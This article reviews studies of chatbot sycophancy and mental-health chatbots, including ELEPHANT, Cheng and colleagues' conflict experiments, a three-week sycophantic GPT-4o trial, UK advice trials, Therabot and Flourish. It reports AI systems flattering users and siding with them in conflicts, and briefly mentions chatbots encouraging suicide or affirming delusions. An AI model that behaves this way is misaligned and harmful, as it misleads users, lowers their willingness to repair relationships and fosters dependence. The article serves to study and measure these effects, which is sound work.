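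These totals mix serious failings with mild ones, since a gently worded criticism can count as indirect. For the paired accounts, the models had to answer with only a verdict, so they couldn't say that both people had a point. Different measures of sycophancy can also disagree. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of their eight models, whereas an earlier test of agreement with factual claims had ranked it the most sycophantic. A developer that reports a low sycophancy score should therefore say which behaviour it measured.

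### Flattering advice in a personal conflict

ELEPHANT measures how often models take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on how this affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone whom users of the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read a reply that either supported or criticised what that person had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half used one that tended to disapprove.

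Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower each average rating was after sycophantic replies.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
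| Felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but they still appeared after one short conversation. In the live experiment, willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of the messages written after critical replies, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies.

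Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher, and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but the flattery changed both groups' judgement to a similar degree. Telling users they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to protect them.

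These experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. The ratings also record only what people were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

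It is also debatable whether being less willing to apologise is a bad result. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had already judged the person to be at fault, but in the live experiment, the chatbot and the researchers heard only one side. Some participants may have been right, and someone who always apologises to a bullying partner might benefit from being told so. But a chatbot that takes nearly everyone's side doesn't distinguish such a person from someone who is in the wrong.

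### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

People who use a chatbot for weeks also have friends and relatives who may disagree with it, which could limit the damage. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,364 US adults. Over three weeks, most of them discussed personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o in up to 12 sessions. One version affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The rest of the participants used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which agreement would be risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

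The people who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice than those who used the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group.

Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, which makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales:

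d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. Here d was 0.20, which is small. An average member of the sycophantic group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

Participants in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so any change was in how those meetings felt. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that friends seem like hard work compared with a chatbot that appears to understand everything immediately. In a separate experiment, they found that people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to get a friend, relative or partner to understand them. The finding on social satisfaction is tentative because the researchers had planned to treat satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

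People who used the sycophantic version for three weeks felt good during the sessions, but their emotional well-being showed no measurable difference from that of people who used the other two versions. Measuring only mood would have missed the difference in social satisfaction, and the sycophantic version would have come out best if the trial had measured only ratings.

Giving people a choice of chatbot wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In another of these experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

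People's views of a chatbot also change as they keep using it. For *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that had access to their earlier sessions or their answers to a survey, and others used one that had no information about them. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed changed more with repeated use than with this personal information. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that participants felt more understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbots couldn't draw on earlier conversations. A rating after one session may therefore differ from the same person's opinion a few days later, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

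### Following advice without feeling better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured both whether people follow a chatbot's advice and how they feel weeks later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies and interests.

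Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. The overall figure was 77.7% when GPT-4o had personal information about the participant and 73.6% when it didn't.

The advice had no lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on a score combining several well-being questionnaires. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. By then, about 6% to 8% of people in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

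People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, where the advice was about things like hobbies. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that a chatbot's advice works. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better anyway.

Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. One 20-minute conversation is also a weak treatment, and most participants had fairly ordinary problems. The researchers filtered out harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the messages. The trial therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people often act on a general chatbot's advice, but that one session of advice doesn't make them feel any better than pleasant small talk does.

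In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial on loneliness, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so although this is often taken as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, lonely people may instead turn to a chatbot more. The random assignment of topics gives stronger evidence. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than freely chosen ones, but also to less emotional dependence. As in the UK trial, the study had no group without a chatbot.

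### Better results from purpose-built tools

The most encouraging results come from chatbots designed to improve mental health. Dartmouth College's Therabot is the best known. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The effects were large for both depression (Cohen's d of about 0.85) and anxiety (about 0.8).

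These participants had real symptoms, and the improvement was big enough to matter in their lives. The researchers also supervised the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger, which a general chatbot's developer doesn't do for each user. The result is therefore good evidence for a carefully built and supervised tool, but it is little guide to what happens when someone with depression uses an ordinary chatbot.

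Flourish is a well-being app with a chatbot that suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use Flourish at least twice a week for six weeks or to go on a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotions (d = 0.33). Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. The app encourages people to contact others, which may be why its results for loneliness look better than those of the general chatbots.

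Students with the app did no better on depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotions. Few of them were ill at the start, so they had less room to improve. Most of the benefits were small and only narrowly statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The colleges' own researchers recruited the students and collected the data, which offers some protection against bias.

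Both trials used waiting lists as controls, which tends to make a treatment look better. People who receive a new app know they are getting help and may expect to improve, while people on a waiting list may put off looking for help elsewhere. An active control group gets a similarly engaging activity, such as the conversations about hobbies in the UK trial, without the component being tested.

The choice of control can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical trial, symptoms fall by 5 points among people who use a new chatbot, 2 points among people on a waiting list and 4.5 points among people who chat about their hobbies. The chatbot's benefit is 3 points compared with waiting, but only half a point compared with chatting about hobbies. The first comparison is useful because waiting is a realistic alternative for many people who can't get a therapist, while the second estimates what the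 therapeutic content adds.

| Chatbot | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one session of personal advice | 2,302 | Chat about hobbies | No difference in well-being after 2–3 weeks |
| GPT-4o, sycophantic for three weeks | 1,364 | Neutral version | Lower social satisfaction (d = 0.20), same emotional well-being |
| Therabot, four weeks | 210 | Waiting list | Less depression (d ≈ 0.85) and anxiety (d ≈ 0.8) |
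| Flourish, six weeks | 486 | Waiting list | More positive emotions (d = 0.33), no change in symptoms |

The better results in the lower half of the table could come from the purpose-built tools, from the easier comparison or from longer use. No trial in the table tested a purpose-built tool against a general chatbot, so the evidence can't show which explanation is right.

### Feeling validated and getting better

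A small pilot study suggests that what people like about a chatbot may differ from what helps them. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues) reports on 125 US adults with at least mild depression or anxiety who used a prototype from Spring Health, where most of VERA-MH's creators work. They received up to $50 a week to use it for about an hour a week. After two weeks, their symptoms of depression and anxiety had each fallen by about a third of a standard deviation.

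Participants who felt heard and validated were more likely to find the chatbot acceptable and to feel a bond with it. But in their first impressions, these feelings had no clear link with improvement in symptoms. Improvement was more closely linked to the impression that the chatbot understood their needs (r = −0.22), seemed professional (−0.25) and gave personalised responses (−0.29), where negative correlations indicate a fall in symptoms. This is consistent with the sycophancy experiments, in which people liked warm agreement but were no happier for it, and with the FACET benchmark's example of the forgotten anniversary, in which the better reply used the details the woman had given.

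With so few participants, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance. The strongest one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in improvement. People who were already starting to recover may also have viewed the chatbot more favorably.

The study had no control group, so participants might have improved anyway. People often sign up for a study when they feel unusually bad. Someone whose depression score is normally 12 might join in a week when it is 15, and be back at 12 two weeks later without any help. This effect, known as regression to the mean, is strongest in people with the highest starting scores, who also improved most in this study. Graupensperger and colleagues call the symptom results exploratory for such reasons.

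It still matters whether people like a chatbot. A chatbot can't help people who stop using it after one irritating reply, and Therabot's users both liked it and improved. Feeling understood for an evening may also be valuable in itself, particularly for someone with nobody else to talk to. But approval is a poor guide to choosing between two chatbots that people are willing to use, especially if people like one of them because it agrees with everything.

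### No score is known to predict outcomes

No published study appears to show that chatbots that score higher on a benchmark of empathy, crisis response or mental health leave their users better off. Most of the trials described here tested a single model, sometimes with different instructions, and none compared models chosen for their different benchmark scores.

The closest evidence comes from the three-week sycophancy trial. Ibrahim and colleagues used automated measures to confirm that their sycophantic version was more sycophantic, and its users later reported less satisfying social lives. This is some evidence that a sycophancy score can be linked to a real effect on people. But the researchers deliberately instructed one version to affirm users throughout, so the trial doesn't show that a model scoring 57% on ELEPHANT is better for people than one scoring 64%.

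In the UK trial, an automated measure of GPT-4o's overall sycophancy had no clear relationship with whether people followed its advice. Flattery alone was associated with following the advice more often, but the researchers found this only when they split sycophancy into parts afterwards. Researchers in the Oxford medical trial did compare benchmark results with participants' results and found little relationship, but they measured whether participants reached the right medical answer, not whether their health improved.

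Developers can act on some benchmark results without an outcome trial. If a chatbot encourages suicide or tells a person with psychosis that strangers are sending them messages, its developer should fix it without waiting for proof that users came to harm. Doctors likewise follow some rules of good practice that nobody has tested in a trial. The case for acting without a trial is much weaker for smaller differences between good models, such as whether a reply should validate a feeling before it asks a question. Clinicians disagree about these, and a benchmark that rewards the wrong choice could lead every developer to adopt it.

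Part of the difficulty is the number of people such a study would need. With the usual statistical standards, a trial that compares two chatbots needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

A trial would need about 22 people per group to detect an effect as large as Therabot's against a waiting list, and 400 per group to detect the effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction. The difference between two good chatbots is probably smaller still. If it were 0.05 standard deviations, each group would need 6,400 people. Even a trial that size would compare only two chatbots, which is too few to show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly.

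The trials also leave out the people who matter most for crisis benchmarks. Spring Health, for example, has both a suicide-risk benchmark, VERA-MH, and data on the symptoms of people who used its own chatbot. But its pilot study excluded anyone who had recently had thoughts of suicide or self-harm, because the company hadn't yet evaluated the chatbot for people with complex needs. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the study can't show whether a good VERA-MH score predicts better outcomes for these people.
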